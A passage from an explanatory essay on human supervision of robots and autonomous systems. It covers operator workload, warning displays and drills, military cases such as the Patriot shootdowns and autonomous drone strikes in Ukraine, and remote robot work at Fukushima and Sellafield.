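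Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the time per intervention. With a wait of 20 seconds, the example becomes 1 + 60 ÷ (20 + 20) = 2.5, so the operator can supervise two robots. They tested the idea with 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. Adding the measured waiting times cut the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

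Most of the delay occurred because operators didn't notice that a drone needed help. This accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, while queues caused only a small part. The 36% reduction came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Only three people tested each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the formula clearly leaves out an important source of delay if it assumes that operators notice every problem at once.

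More recent figures show that average intervention time can be a misleading guide to how many robots one person can supervise. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured robots learning to handle objects. In the task that needed the most help, handling a test tube, a robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of intervention. At that rate, ten robots would keep one person busy 30.8% of the time, and the basic formula would allow more than 30 robots. But these are projections from one robot, and they don't show how many alerts could arrive at once.

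*GURU* (2026) describes field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, though the person's workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. It also notes that US civil rules allow a person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. One person may be able to manage a hundred robots when most can operate safely on their own, but may still be unable to stop a particular robot in time.

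### Displays that show the reason and the time left

A useful warning tells the operator what is wrong, how much time is left and what the robot will do if nobody responds. "Obstacle" is much less helpful than "person 6 metres ahead, 8 seconds to contact, stopping in 3 seconds". The operator can check the reason against the camera image and use the time left to decide which robot to help first.

The evidence supports displays that help people check the machine, but not simply giving them more advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews research on people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs encourage people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. They also report that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or take too much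 effort to understand.

One display that Cummings and Mitchell tested highlighted periods when several drones would need attention and suggested schedule changes. Operators fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones, so their queues grew when the workload was high. In an Army experiment on trapping a moving vehicle with four robots, a display of how far the robots had strayed from the best solution made little difference, apparently because the ordinary map already showed enough.

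It is easy to calculate how much time is left before a robot reaches a known obstacle, but much harder to predict a failure. *EgoOddball* (2026), which examines systems that try to detect robot failures from camera images, found a small improvement in prediction but could not confirm that it gave a useful early warning. A countdown based on distance and speed therefore deserves more trust than one based on a model's prediction of failure, and the display should show which kind it is.

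### Drills with injected faults

Drills can give operators the practice they lose through automation. Instructors inject a fault, such as a frozen camera image or a robot that ignores its route, and record whether the operator notices and how long it takes to stop the robot. Cowen and Williams recommend regular practice with critical events, although they don't test it.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people using AI agents to write software found hidden defects more often immediately after a visible failure, but this advantage shrank if the agent had completed a task correctly since the failure. If robot operators behave similarly, an annual drill may preserve their skill but will do little to keep them alert for the rest of the year. Short, unannounced staged faults spread across ordinary shifts should work better.

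Introducing simulated faults during live work is risky because the operator's response may create a real danger. Draper and colleagues describe a Dutch training system for fighter aircraft that marks every simulated object on the display with a small "v". The mark prevents confusion, but it also means the pilot knows that the event is a test. Instructors can use marked faults to let operators practise their response on real equipment, and save surprise faults for simulators or for robots that can stop safely at any moment.

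### Limits on workload

A limit on the number of robots per operator is simple to enforce, but it should depend on what the robots are doing. Three robots crossing an empty yard may need less attention than one passing a scaffolding crew. The 70% figure is a reasonable starting point for a plant without its own measurements. A second operator should be available when several robots need help at once.

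Sudden changes in workload also matter. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms and asked them to report the colour of the one drone that vanished in each clip. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight or more drones from one clip to the next. When it shrank by two, participants still felt busier than usual for a swarm of the smaller size. Watching clips is much simpler than supervising robots, but the results suggest handing over robots a few at a time at a shift change. They also suggest that an overloaded operator may not recover as soon as one robot leaves.

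*Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) models robots that decide whether to join the queue for the operator or try to handle a problem alone. This makes sense for a robot that is unsure which corridor to take, but it would be dangerous for safety alarms, because the robot might misjudge the problem and never ask for help.

### Permission to stop and what silence means

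An operator may notice a danger and still wait. Stopping the machine causes immediate, visible disruption, and the operator looks foolish if nothing was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. This is only indirect evidence about robot operators, but being blamed less for inaction would give them a reason to let the machine carry on.

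Suppose each stop costs a plant $2,000 in lost work, and one stop in 50 prevents an accident that would cost $500,000. The average stop then saves $10,000, five times its cost. But 49 out of 50 stops will look like a waste of money, so a manager who criticises each of them will teach operators not to stop the machine. Operators need written authority to stop it without asking anyone, and managers should not count needless stops against them. Managers can still discuss what happened with the operator, since someone who keeps stopping the machine for shadows may need a better camera or more training.

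The robot also needs a default for when the operator doesn't answer. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), most participants preferred a robot that asks for help. Asking is useful only if the robot does something sensible when it gets no answer, such as slowing down after a few seconds and then halting. If the operator has only a veto, the robot treats silence as agreement, which is a reason to require approval instead.

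Another Army experiment complicates the case for requiring approval. Simulated pedestrians crossed a robot's path, and the automation chose the correct response either 60% or 90% of the time. Operators did better overall when they could veto the automation's choices than when they had to approve each one, because in the approval mode they often second-guessed correct choices. They trusted that mode more than full autonomy, even though they did worse with it.

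That result counts against Cowen and Williams's preference for approval, but it doesn't show that a weapon should fire when its operator is silent. As Barnes and colleagues describe it, the score counted correct responses and treated all mistakes as equally bad, so it can't establish which default is safer when a wrong action could kill.

### When intervention makes things worse

Giving people more opportunities to intervene may seem unwise if they reject so much good advice and interrupt robots that are doing well. Jiang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this objection. They had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels, with one chance in each tunnel to send it somewhere else. The 11 novices intervened earlier than the others, and afterwards the robot did not explore a significantly larger area than it would have alone. In one tunnel, where the robot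 ran into serious trouble only near the end, it did better without any human help. Novices were also about as confident as experienced operators.

In the same study's other three tunnels, intervention generally helped, especially when it came from the five experienced participants, who gave the robot time to recover by itself. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) found that operators improved the results of 16 real-world search and rescue missions and freed robots from trouble faster, although those supervising robots were slower to review the information the robots sent.

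Whether an operator helps depends on how often the machine is right. Suppose it makes 100 decisions, of which 90 are right, and the operator corrects 6 of the 10 mistakes. If all errors are equally bad, the operator does more harm than good if they also wrongly override more than 6 of the 90 correct decisions. If the machine is right only 60 times and the operator corrects the same share of its mistakes, 24 out of 40, that limit rises to 24 wrong overrides. As the machine improves, operators need to be more selective about overriding it, even though they get less practice.

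But errors are rarely equally harmful. If each of the machine's 10 mistakes would do ten times as much harm as a needless stop, correcting 6 of them justifies up to 60 needless stops. The objection is therefore weak for an inspection robot that can halt safely on a flat floor. It is much stronger when stopping is dangerous, as with an aircraft in flight or a gun defending a ship from a missile, or when the operator has less information than the machine and too little time to get more.

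It also applies more to steering than to stopping. Jiang's participants chose a new destination for the robot rather than stopping it and leaving it in a safe state, and novices often chose badly. A plant could let anyone nearby stop a robot but let only trained operators redirect it or override its safeguards.

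## Human control in military operations

Weapons differ greatly in how much an operator can do after launch. An operator can usually stop a ground robot until it fires or explodes, but nobody can recall a drone built without an antenna.

| System | Who sets the mission | Who approves force | Last chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated robot or drone | The commander, then the operator as the task unfolds | The operator, within the commander's orders | The moment it fires or explodes, if the link holds |
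| Supervised air defence | Commanders, who choose the mode and the rules for identifying threats | The crew, or nobody in automatic mode | The launch of the interceptor |
| Drone that locks on to a target | The commander and the pilot | The pilot, who picks the target | The loss of the link |
| Drone that searches an area without a link | Whoever programs the area and the target types | Nobody approves the specific target | The launch, or the moment the link goes |

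### Ground robots and drones under remote control

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had captured a Russian position in the Kharkiv region and taken prisoners without sending in infantry. By the brigade's account, flying drones and a ground robot loaded with explosives struck the position first. When a second robot approached, the surviving soldiers signalled on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender. The operators held off, and a drone led the men to the Ukrainian lines. The brigade had an interest in publicising the story, but it also released video.

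The operators could accept the surrender because they had live video, a working link and the authority to call off the attack. The second robot was on its way to destroy the dugout, as the plan allowed. To recognise the surrender, a machine set to attack any soldier in the area would have needed to read the message on the cardboard and understand it.

Ground robots lose contact more easily than drones because their antennas are close to the ground, where hills and buildings block the signal. A drone overhead can relay the signal, though the enemy may shoot the drone down. A robot that loses contact should not always halt. If a robot full of explosives stops on a road, it blocks the road, and somebody then has to approach the robot. A robot carrying a wounded soldier should not stop in the open at all.

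An armed ground robot needs one soldier to drive and another to watch and decide whether to shoot, since an operator who is busy steering misses too much. An army that buys robots because it is short of soldiers will be tempted to give both jobs to one person.

### What the Patriot crews could see

The crew of a Patriot air-defence battery can approve each shot (a human in the loop) or let the system fire automatically (a human on the loop). During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

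The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. An inquiry by Britain's Ministry of Defence, published in 2004, found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft's flight path fit the computer's very broad criteria, which covered such missiles worldwide instead of the ones Iraq might have. The battery also queried the aircraft's identity electronically and got no reply, most probably because the transponder had failed.

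The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. They had time to check the symbol but very little to check it against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked information about the wider airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

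On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the aircraft had been mistaken for an Iraqi ballistic missile. According to John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, an officer at the battalion's control centre saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the launchers from standby to ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it then fired without anyone giving an order to engage.

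Nobody approved the shot at the F/A-18, so requiring approval might have saved White. But the crew did approve the shot at the Tornado. Narrower criteria for the missile symbol, or a radio connection to someone who knew where the British aircraft were, would have been more useful there than another approval step.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor connections between batteries and other sensors, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. It wanted operators to have more control. It also pointed out that real targets had been rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles.

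With those numbers, even a very accurate system is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that it mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties it raises about four false alarms, against nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the missile symbols on the screen are friendly aircraft. A crew told that the system is right 99.99% of the time would be unlikely to expect so many of its missile warnings to be wrong.

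Cheap drones have since led much smaller units to adopt automated air defence. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them, in July 2026. Automatic aiming does not determine whether a person or the machine fires. If a crew has to approve the shot, it will need to know which drones overhead are its own, the same information the Patriot crews lacked.

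### Drones that finish the attack after jamming

Until 2026, armies in Ukraine used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target an operator had already picked, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

The pilot of such a drone chooses a specific object on live video before jamming cuts the link. Once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call off the attack, or correct the software if two similar vans pass each other and it starts following the wrong one.

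Losing the link to a drone after it locks on to a target matters more the longer the drone then flies alone. A drone that locks on from 1,000 metres away and flies at 20 metres a second reaches its target in 50 seconds. If jamming cuts the link 400 metres from the target, the pilot can cancel the attack during the first 30 seconds but not the last 20. In 20 seconds, a person can walk 28 metres and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers nearly 280. The street at impact may therefore be quite different from the scene the pilot approved.

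A commander can limit this by forbidding pilots to lock on from further than, say, 300 metres, which would cap the uncontrolled flight at 15 seconds. However, jamming will then defeat more attacks before the pilot gets close enough to lock on. The limit is probably not worth those lost attacks on an empty stretch of the front, but it often would be in a town, and an army could set different distances for the two.

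### The test near Bakhmut

Weapons that search an area remove the pilot's choice of target as well. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* made public a Ukrainian test of such drones, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center.

SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a set area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". In this mode they were to find and attack any target there. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying that there was no connection and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed".

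Nobody watched the attack, so the deaths are inferred. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that people flew other drones over the area afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. This is plausible evidence that the autonomous drones killed them, but artillery and ordinary drones were also killing soldiers near Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test.

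Even the date of the test is uncertain. Small Wars Journal gives mid-2024, while SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. But Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 the Russians were attacking at Chasiv Yar. The only source for the account is a man whose company makes drones and who thinks Ukraine should relax its rules on autonomous targeting.

If the account is right, the people who programmed the drones controlled only the area and the moment of release. "Any target" is about the broadest target profile possible. It would cover a wounded man, a soldier with a cardboard sign, a farmer who had stayed behind or a lost Ukrainian patrol. InternetUA also notes that nobody has shown whether the drones chose and hit targets as well as pilots do, so it is unclear what the army gained by giving up control.

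Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal, and a Ukrainian commander cited by InternetUA says people always make the key decisions for his drones. But Meduza reports that the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets by themselves. The government may well see no contradiction because these systems are being tested rather than fielded, but the danger to anyone in the test area is the same.

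### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had been operating without a human link. Its account relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others that struck the city.

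The drones were Molniyas, which look like small model aeroplanes. The physical findings support some conclusions much better than others.

| Finding, as reported | What it shows | What still has to be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none in the group of about six sent radio signals | Nobody could steer them or call them off | That software chose the target, since a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a link |
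| The module from the Zaporizhzhia drone held unencrypted images of the terrain | The drone could navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures | That it was navigating correctly on its last approach |
| The code contained categories of target | Someone had trained the software to recognise and attack them | That it had picked out a particular tank at this gas station |

Investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where it was to choose a final target by itself, probably a propane tank. The findings fit this account well, but the public has not seen the code, and the investigators belong to one side of the war. The Times reporters photographed Nvidia computing modules, which cost a few hundred dollars each, inside two other drones. According to Meduza, the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

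The drone failed to get round a building near the gas station and exploded there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) says it hit a wall and scattered shrapnel. The collision caused the deaths, not the choice of target, so having a person approve the choice of tank would not have prevented them. Human pilots also hit walls, but one with live video might have steered round the building or turned away.

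The term "fully autonomous" also understates the human role. Somebody decided to send an explosive drone to a gas station in a city, where people would be near the tanks whichever one the software picked. Somebody also decided to leave out the antenna, which meant the Russians gave up control for the whole flight before take-off, whereas jamming on the front line takes control away from a pilot who wanted to keep it.

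Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, The Insider reports. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. In tests on an inhabited city, any navigation fault is likely to endanger civilians.

### Why armies want less intervention

Jamming is the best military reason for giving up control, because drones succeed much more often when they can navigate by themselves. Flying without a radio link also protects the pilot, because an enemy can trace radio signals and shell the place they come from. But a drone that locks on to a target chosen by its pilot already solves most of this problem, since it can fly the last few hundred metres by itself. Jamming is a reason to let the drone also decide whom to attack only where the link fails before any pilot can find a target.

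The need for speed is a good reason to reduce human control in air defence but a weak one elsewhere. A battery under missile attack may have less time to decide than the minute the Patriot crew had. Infantry in a trench will usually still be there after a pilot has spent ten more seconds looking at them. An army can lose a fleeting target by waiting, but it can usually send another drone.

Having a person approve every drone attack would take fewer people than the number of drones suggests. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told The Washington Times (2024) that he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. Ukraine launches up to 9,000 drones a day, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026). If every one of them attacked something and a person spent 90 seconds on each approval, the approvals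 would take 225 hours a day, or about 28 people working eight-hour shifts, and an army operating on that scale could supply them.

But attacks come unevenly. According to Small Wars Journal, Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that requires a person only at the last step. If 64 enemy drones arrived within two minutes, approving each interception at the same pace would take 48 people. The number and speed of the drones are a good reason to let the crew veto interceptions instead of approving each one, because the targets are objects, but they are a much weaker reason to let software hunt soldiers.

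Some military writers think it is a mistake to focus on intervention. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that policy should define appropriate human judgment across the whole engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. The research organisation CNA (2018) similarly urged the UN talks to concentrate on preventing mistaken attacks rather than on human control as a process. The Tornado case supports this view, since the most important mistakes came before anyone sat down at the screen.

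But better planning does not help once the plan has gone wrong, and the Tornado's crew might have lived if the battery had waited before firing. Judging weapons by their results also requires knowing those results. After the Bakhmut test, people had to fly over the field to count the bodies, and they could not establish what the drones had classified those men as.

### What soldiers say about judgment

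Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), he recalls that twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

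Ramos concludes that a machine should not make such decisions in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks telling these apart takes an understanding of intent and context that software lacks. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less for them to misidentify.

His story is odd support for human judgment, because human judgment failed in it. All his sources agreed, and he did what most officers would have done. Ramos acknowledges this and says that a system that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The story is therefore better evidence for giving commanders such a system than for having them decide without one. It doesn't show that a machine would have done worse with the same reports.

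Ramos shows how a person can answer for a mistake. Within minutes, he could say what he had been told, why he believed it and what he had ordered. Nobody could give that account of a death in the Bakhmut test, even if the drones made fewer mistakes than Rangers do.

People with military experience disagree about autonomous weapons. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who helped plan the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, argues that these weapons can make the use of force more ethical if experienced operators who know the law employ them. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, he calls attempts to ban them counterproductive. Much of his difference with Ramos may come from his career having been in the air and Ramos's war on the ground. They could probably agree about a missile over the sea, but would be much less likely to agree about a drone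 over a village. Ramos has the stronger position on the drone, at least until someone shows that software can recognise a surrender.

Fear of rivals also shapes the debate. Ross Coffman, a retired US Army lieutenant general, told Schogol of Task & Purpose that the United States is not using AI to replace humans but that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to. He gave the example of a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. Such a weapon would be a crude improvement on the landmine, and an army that copied it to keep up would gain little else.

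### Who decides under the new American doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for joint targeting, the process by which the armed forces find, choose and attack targets, but it has not published the text. Bloomberg reported on the doctrine in June, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises the main change. Under the existing procedure, a person starts each action. The new doctrine foresees systems in which AI could start some steps itself while a person supervises.

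A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders still decide on the use of force. Wondrasek reads the change as the end of the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger, but the reported wording does not go that far. Software could start every targeting step that comes before firing, such as searching images, proposing a target and matching it with a weapon, while a commander still approved the attack.

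The steps before approval still matter. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that by the time an AI asks someone to approve a particular strike, it is already too late for real control. This is an overstatement, because a person who can refuse still has some control. But if software reduces 500 possible targets to 10 and an officer approves 8 of them, the officer has judged only those 10. Nobody has judged the 490 that the software dropped or checked whether the 10 should have ranked highest. An officer who starts the search at least has to decide what to look for.

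The Pentagon may soon change its rules for autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, President Trump told it in June 2026 to rewrite Directive 3000.09, which sets those rules.

Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing authorities if legislation does not pass.

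The memo describes the command's mission mainly as building and sustaining large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. As reported, it does not give the command authority over individual attacks. In June, the Senate committee's draft defence act proposed a similar command that would employ its forces through the other combatant commands. Under that arrangement, the commander responsible for a region would still decide whether to attack, and the new command would supply the drones, train the crews and write the doctrine.

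Whoever writes the doctrine and trains the crews could affect control a good deal, because they can decide how far from a target a pilot may lock on, how many drones one person supervises and whether a drone turns back when it loses its link. A regional commander in the middle of a war will mostly use the drones as supplied.

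## Human control in nuclear work

Nobody jams the link to a robot in a nuclear plant, and its operator can usually stop it and take an hour to think. Once the robot has stopped, though, it may be impossible for anyone to go in and retrieve it.

### Where nobody can fetch the robot

Three reactors melted down in 2011 at Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). TEPCO's *Results of RPV internal investigation using the existing reactor water level instrument* (2026) reports radiation of up to about 70 gray an hour, measured during an inspection of the Unit 2 reactor. A gray is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a whole-body dose of about 5 gray kills roughly half of the people who receive it and are not treated. At 70 gray an hour, a person would absorb that dose in a little over four minutes.

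Contamination is a separate problem. Radioactive dust clings to whatever goes in, so a robot may need cleaning when it comes out, or may itself have become radioactive waste.

Radiation also destroys electronics, and Chiou and colleagues point out that a robot that breaks down can block the way for the next one. In October 2011 a tracked robot called Quince lost its communication cable on the third floor of the Unit 2 building, and its crew had to leave it there. In February 2017 another robot got stuck on a rail inside Unit 2's containment vessel, the shell around the reactor, and TEPCO cut its cable and abandoned it.

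A robot that fails may also drop its load. If a waste container breaks open in a corridor, it can contaminate the only way in. A long tool that jams halfway through the wall of a containment vessel blocks the valve that should close behind it.

### Two halts and less than a gram of fuel

The melted fuel has mixed with metal and other reactor parts to form what engineers call debris. Asia News Network's *Second trial retrieval of debris at Fukushima nuclear power plant in Japan* puts the total in the three reactors at about 880 tons. Before planning how to remove it all, TEPCO wanted small samples to analyse.

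It used an extendable device, like a fishing rod, with a gripper at the end. The device sat in a sealed metal enclosure outside an opening in Unit 2's containment vessel, with an isolation valve in between. Workers beside the enclosure pushed the device in with pipes that they connected behind it, and a crew in a remote operations room watched through its cameras.

On 22 August 2024, workers were about to connect the first of the five pipes when they noticed it was the wrong one. They stopped before the device reached the valve. According to TEPCO's *Causes and Countermeasures for Suspension of Unit 2 PCV Fuel Debris Trial* (2024), the mistake began on 27 July, when contractors carrying the pipes neared their planned radiation dose for the day. They left one pipe behind and reported they had moved all five. Their manager did not go to check, because of the radiation. When he found the missing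 pipe the next day, he took it for a different one and had it placed fourth instead of first.

Radiation in the work area reached 4 millisieverts an hour. Japanese law limits radiation workers to 100 millisieverts over five years, an average of 20 a year. At that rate, a worker would receive the yearly average in five hours. Workers therefore had good reason to leave quickly, and the plan should have allowed for this. Workers in full-face masks could hardly read the pipe numbers, and the remote crew could not see them at all. TEPCO had treated carrying pipes as general preparation, so it did not check the work or have the workers rehearse it.

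TEPCO then adopted a sensible rule to stop work whenever it cannot confirm that a task went as planned. Japan's industry ministry (METI, 2024) had also urged the company to manage the work properly.

The device passed the valve on 10 September. A week later, both cameras at its tip stopped sending pictures. TEPCO's *Replacing the Cameras for the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024) names high radiation as a probable cause. The crew pulled the device back into the enclosure rather than try to pick up debris without those cameras. They switched the cameras off and on and later tried a higher voltage, but neither restored the pictures.

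Workers had to replace the cameras by hand through a hatch, which brought them close to the radiation the robot was meant to keep people away from. They wore cotton gloves under three layers of rubber ones. They had first tried out the job on a full-size replica, and TEPCO built a small room around the hatch to contain contamination.

TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024) reports that the crew restarted on 28 October and gripped a piece of debris two days later. The crew could bring it out only if it gave off less than 24 millisieverts an hour at 20 centimetres, a limit TEPCO had set in advance. TEPCO confirmed on 6 November that the sample was below the limit and sealed it in a container the next day (TEPCO, 2024). The sample weighed about 0.7 grams, and retrieving it took 77 days from the first attempt.

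For the second attempt, in April 2025, TEPCO fitted new cameras and a steadier, larger gripper, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO to begin second trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2025). METI's *Progress Status and Future Challenges of the Mid-and-Long-Term Roadmap toward Decommissioning* gives the weight of that sample as 0.187 grams. The two samples together are about a billionth of the debris.

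People directed every step of both retrievals. Human control did not prevent the two halts, because one began with a pipe in a corridor and the other with a camera, but it meant that both ended with the device somewhere people could reach.

### Freezing a 22-metre arm

TEPCO has replaced the rod with a 22-metre robotic arm that weighs 4.6 tonnes. The arm can reach much more of the vessel, but it enters through the same opening with a gap of only 10 to 20 millimetres. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) explains how people control the arm. Engineers wrote its movement programs and tested them repeatedly on full-size replicas of the opening. In the remote room, an operator moves the arm with a mouse while checking its joint angles, its speed, the camera images and a virtual model of the surroundings.

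The path is programmed in advance, and the operator decides whether to continue along it. The enclosure also holds a two-armed manipulator, which people steer by hand to change tools and cameras. This division makes sense because the path through the opening is always the same and engineers can test it, whereas a loose cable or a stiff connector may need a different movement each time.

When the power is cut or fails, the arm stops and holds its position, so it doesn't fall on anything. In the joint motor that TEPCO describes, a permanent magnet applies a brake whenever the power is off, and an electromagnet releases the brake when the power is on.

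The same brake can also trap the arm. In July 2026, during checks before the arm entered the vessel, the brake on one joint would not release. TEPCO found no electrical fault, and neither vibration nor a higher voltage freed the brake, so it concluded that the motor needed replacing. The arm was still in its enclosure, with the isolation valve closed. If the brake had failed this way inside the vessel, the arm could have been left bent in an opening barely wider than itself.

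TEPCO had prepared for failures like this:

| What fails | What the crew plans to do |
|---|---|
| A motor shows an unusual current | Withdraw the arm and test it before it fails |
| The motor at the tip | Cut off the tip, recover the rest and end the investigation |
| Every camera on the arm | Bring the arm back with the program and the virtual model |
| The arm cannot come back | Consider cutting it away, which would take a long time |

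TEPCO's *２号機 PCV内部調査・試験的取り出し作業の状況* (2026) lists a forced withdrawal of the arm among the tests its engineers have completed at the replica site. TEPCO also had crews practise recovering the arm in an emergency (TEPCO, 2025). When the arm has to stay in the vessel, the crew straightens it so that it is easier to pull out if something goes wrong.

Radiation keeps damaging a robot arm after it stops. If the arm's camera can take a total dose of 20,000 gray and the arm has frozen where the dose rate is 50 gray an hour, the camera will last 400 hours, or less than 17 days. A crew can safely take an afternoon to decide what to do with the arm, but probably not a month.

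The arm entered the reactor on 2 October 2026, after four postponements. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) describes its first tasks as cutting away rails and cables with high-pressure water and collecting images and 3D data. The local newspaper Iwaki Minpo reports that this stage should take three to four months and that TEPCO aims to remove a few more grams by the end of March 2027.

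### Legged robots at Sellafield

A mobile robot is easier to lose than an arm bolted to its enclosure. Sellafield Ltd, which is cleaning up Britain's largest nuclear site, uses Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to survey and map hazardous buildings. Spot balances and places its feet by itself, while a person drives it or sets its route and decides what to do about what it finds.

The robot's default on losing contact, sitting down and switching off, is less suitable here than in an ordinary plant. How much that matters depends on the radiation level. In a corridor with 4 millisieverts an hour, like the one at Fukushima, two workers who need 15 minutes to carry the robot out receive 1 millisievert each, or 2 in total. A worker who needs two hours to do the survey by hand receives 8 millisieverts. If the robot fails, workers must carry it out and then do the survey themselves, for a total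 dose of 10 millisieverts. Using the robot therefore lowers the average dose as long as it fails in fewer than four out of five surveys.

At 500 millisieverts an hour, the same rescue would give each worker 125 millisieverts, more than the Japanese limit for five years, so the robot would have to stay where it was. In such a room, it makes more sense for Spot to walk back the way it came or to trail a cable that maintains the link, though a cable can fail too, as happened with Quince. A second robot that can drag the first one out is better still, and somebody should test the dragging before either robot goes in.

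Drones avoid rubble and stairs, but they can't wait for long. TEPCO (2026) flew very small ones inside Unit 3's containment vessel on 5 March 2026, with a crew in a remote room. The crew spent about two hours preparing, and the day's flying ended 50 minutes after the first take-off. A drone that runs out of power inside the vessel comes down wherever it is. That is a good reason to build drones that are small, cheap and unlikely to block anything, so that losing one is tolerable.

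### The licensee's responsibility

If a robot causes an accident at a nuclear site, the company that holds the site's licence is the first to answer for it in law. Article 9 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety gives the licence holder prime responsibility for the safety of a nuclear installation. As in other industries, the company can't transfer that responsibility by contract. TEPCO's contractors put the pipes in the wrong order, yet TEPCO named its own failure to check as the main cause. British regulators expect a licensee to be an "intelligent customer", with enough in-house knowledge to judge the work it buys.

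Condition 26 of the standard British licence forbids operations that may affect safety unless suitably qualified and experienced people control and supervise them. These people don't have to approve each movement, so a robot may follow a tested program. But a licensee that let a robot work in a hazardous area without a competent person in charge would breach its licence. The regulator can also order a licensee to shut down an operation.

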